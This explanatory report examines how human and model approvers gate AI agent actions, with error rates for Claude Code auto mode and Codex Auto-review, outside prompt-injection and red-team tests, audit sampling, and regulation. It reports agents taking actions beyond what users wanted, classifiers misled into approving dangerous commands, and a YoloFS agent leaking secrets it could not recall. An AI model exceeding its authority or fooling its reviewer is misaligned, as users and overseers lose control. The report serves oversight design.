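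Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model decides whether an action may go ahead. Its published totals imply these results:

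| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. In this study, people added little of the different judgement expected from a second approver.

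The testers also became less careful as they worked. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and didn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a finance employee protecting her own company's money might do much better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more likely than that figure to apply to her, because it comes from repetition.

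People are more critical of some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may concern style rather than safety, but users are clearly not approving everything. An employee may likewise think harder about accepting a supplier's new bank account than about the sixtieth invoice of the day.

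Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox.

Human attention is also expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a software company's field technology chief, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The writer would reserve human judgement for cases such as suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new counterparty. A company could apply this to invoices by having code approve routine payments to known accounts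 and sending an employee only the few that need judgement.

### What the approver of a payment has to see

An attentive approver can still fail if the request leaves out important information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that tells a coding agent to clear out old build files and rebuild the program. What the command deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so it removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. An approver who sees only the command cannot tell which it will delete.

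Wu and colleagues tested this using a language model as the approver and 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe twin that had the same request and command. When the approver read the whole conversation but had no evidence of what the command would do, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When the researchers first ran each command in a sandbox and gave the approver a short report of its effects, false blocks fell to 1.0% and harm to 7.8%. When the approver saw only the command and the report, harm fell further to 1.0%, and there were no false blocks.

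The researchers designed both the system and this benchmark, which contains no attacker who adapts to the check. But a person would face the same difficulty. For the drills, the request "Pay the tool supplier's October invoice, $4,200?" reads the same whether 50 or 60 arrived. The approver needs something closer to this:

- **Payment:** $4,200 to the tool supplier, at the account on file, which last changed two years ago
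- **Ordered:** 60 drills at $70
- **Received, by the warehouse's count:** 50 drills
- **Already paid on this order:** $0
- **Owed for goods received:** $3,500
- **Reason for review:** the payment is $700 more than the amount owed

Ordinary code should fetch each figure from its source and show the exact payment the executor will send. The screen should not lead with the maker's explanation, since people notice fewer errors in confidently worded reasoning. The approver also needs time to investigate and a way to refuse or ask questions. If her manager judges her only on how quickly suppliers are paid, she has a reason to ignore the $700.

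Rolling back a sandbox can't undo a bank transfer, so the company's software has to work out a payment's effects from records.

The company also needs proof that a person gave the approval. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* argues that an approval record means nothing if the agent can click the approval button itself. For higher-risk requests, it recommends requiring something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap, and recording what the person saw.

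### Models that approve in place of people

In coding agents, a reviewing model now makes many of the decisions that users used to make. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading and searching files need no review, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them.

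The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the same information for longer before making a final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither can persuade it. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

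Codex uses a similar arrangement called Auto-review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent works in a sandbox and that a separate agent, instead of a person, reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and asks the user after the other 3, whereas without the reviewer it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

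### The error rates that developers publish

Both developers have tested their reviewers for misses (false acceptances) and false alarms (false rejections):

| Reviewer | Test cases | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 17% | – |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
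| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | – |
| Auto-review | Real requests that OpenAI staff had approved | – | 0.9% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |

The 17% that Anthropic calls the honest number represents about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because its cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

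In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A payment reviewer could similarly treat "sort out what we owe the tool supplier" as permission to change the supplier's bank details.

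Auto-review's false-alarm rate is based on the assumption that the users' approvals were correct. If they approved carelessly, the figure partly measures how closely the reviewer matches careless decisions. Auto-review's 0.7% miss rate covers only three kinds of prompt injection. The rate rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of those misses too minor to block. They don't state how many cases each test contained.

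Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it never reviews what an agent does inside the sandbox.

### What outside tests have found

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe *Measuring the Permission Gate* as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, reach or risk of the action was not. Of the actions that should have been stopped, 81.0% went through (uncertainty range 74% to 87%). Part of the reason is that 36.8% of state-changing actions were edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier never reviews. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of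 the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% to differences in the tasks. They chose requests that are hard to judge and tested a version from early 2026. A company whose employees give agents vague instructions may get results closer to 81.0% than to 17%.

Wu and colleagues later tested auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's own model. Harm occurred in 14.8% of 682 tasks on a public benchmark and in 62.7% of the tasks that hid the harmful code in a tool. Replacing the classifier with their own effects-based approver cut these rates to 10.0% and 6.9%.

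Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, an AI safety company, for outside tests. Apollo built synthetic attacks and shared some of them so that Anthropic could strengthen the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% was measured partly on attacks Anthropic had already seen, but the classifier also improved on a set that Apollo had withheld.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded when the newest Claude models ran without it. With only 72 separate scenarios, the true success rate under auto mode could also be as high as about 4%. Auto-review made a larger difference on Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where it reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

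None of these tests repeats the ones the developers used for their own figures, which relied on internal records. *Ajar* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code, so outsiders can test it only inside Claude Code. Auto-review's code is public.

### Checking payments after they have gone out

An auditor examines payments after the bank has made them. She needs a log that the maker, verifier and executor can add to but not change, and a statement directly from the bank. Matching the two finds payments that nobody approved, but not those approved by mistake, so she also has to recheck some approved payments using the original evidence.

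A random sample is enough if errors are fairly common. Suppose 1% of a large number of payments are wrong. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one wrong payment is:

- 1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

If the auditor recognises only a share *r* of the wrong payments she examines, the chance that she finds at least one is:

- 1 − (1 − 0.01 × *r*)^300

| Share of wrong payments the auditor recognises | Chance of finding at least one |
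|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| Half | 78% |
| 13.6%, the testers' rate in Anthropic's study | 34% |

An auditor who recognises half the errors would need a sample of about 600 to get back to 95%. The company can measure what share she recognises by planting known errors among the records she checks, much as Anthropic did with its testers. It could test approvers the same way, as long as the executor cannot pay the planted invoices.

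For the drills, the auditor has to use the warehouse's count, not the maker's note. Her sample should also include some refused payments, because she can't find false rejections by checking only approved ones. Neither the maker nor the people under review should be able to predict or influence which payments she picks.

Random sampling is poor at finding a single fraud. If one of 10,000 payments goes to a criminal, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Auditors can improve their chances by checking every payment above a certain size and every payment to a new or changed account, then sampling the rest.

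### When it is acceptable to find out later

A gate can prevent a wrong payment, while an audit can only detect it afterwards. An audit is often enough when the company can reverse the mistake, for example by asking the tool supplier to credit a $700 overpayment on the next invoice. But if the company pays money into a criminal's account, the money may be gone before the audit begins.

Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, among other systems. It lets a coding agent run each command, shows it what changed, and relies on it to undo any damage. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. On the public benchmark, YoloFS left more harm than having no approval at all (21.2% against 19.7%). The researchers attribute this to passwords and other secrets that nobody could take back once the agent had sent them. The difference is small, and the two systems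 ran in different software.

Audits can still limit the damage from a repeated fault. If a misread rule causes one wrong payment every working day, a monthly audit may find the fault after about 20 wrong payments and a weekly audit after five. A company can also audit some payments before they are made. If the executor holds approved payments until the evening, the auditor can check a sample while they can still be cancelled.

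### What standards and rules ask for

AU-9, a control in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, requires an organisation to protect its audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert designated staff when it detects any of these. Optional additions include storing logs on a separate system and requiring two people to authorise the deletion of records. US federal agencies must apply it to their information systems. Private companies mostly adopt it by choice or because a contract requires it.

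OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard* is a voluntary catalogue from a community of security specialists. Version 1.0 has 191 testable requirements at three levels, and OWASP recommends that most production systems meet at least the second. In the chapter on agents, for example, C9.4.3 requires an agent's identifying credentials to change on a defined schedule.

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by her face. It does not cover other uses, such as an agent that pays invoices. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act is binding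 law, although its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

Singapore's framework is closer to the payment pipeline. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) in July 2026. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. No action goes ahead until the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it, and the institution keeps records for later review. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR also covers when to call in a human reviewer and is aimed at agents that initiate payments, among others. But Baker McKenzie notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

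AU-9 and Article 14(5) don't require a company to measure a verifier's error rate, and OWASP's standard and SAFR are voluntary. Chandrasekhar and colleagues, who are lawyers, recommend periodic testing, under realistic and adversarial conditions, of agents that have significant authority. Article 14(5) requires competent reviewers but doesn't specify how many errors they must catch. If two people each independently caught 13.6% of wrong matches, about 75% would still get past both.
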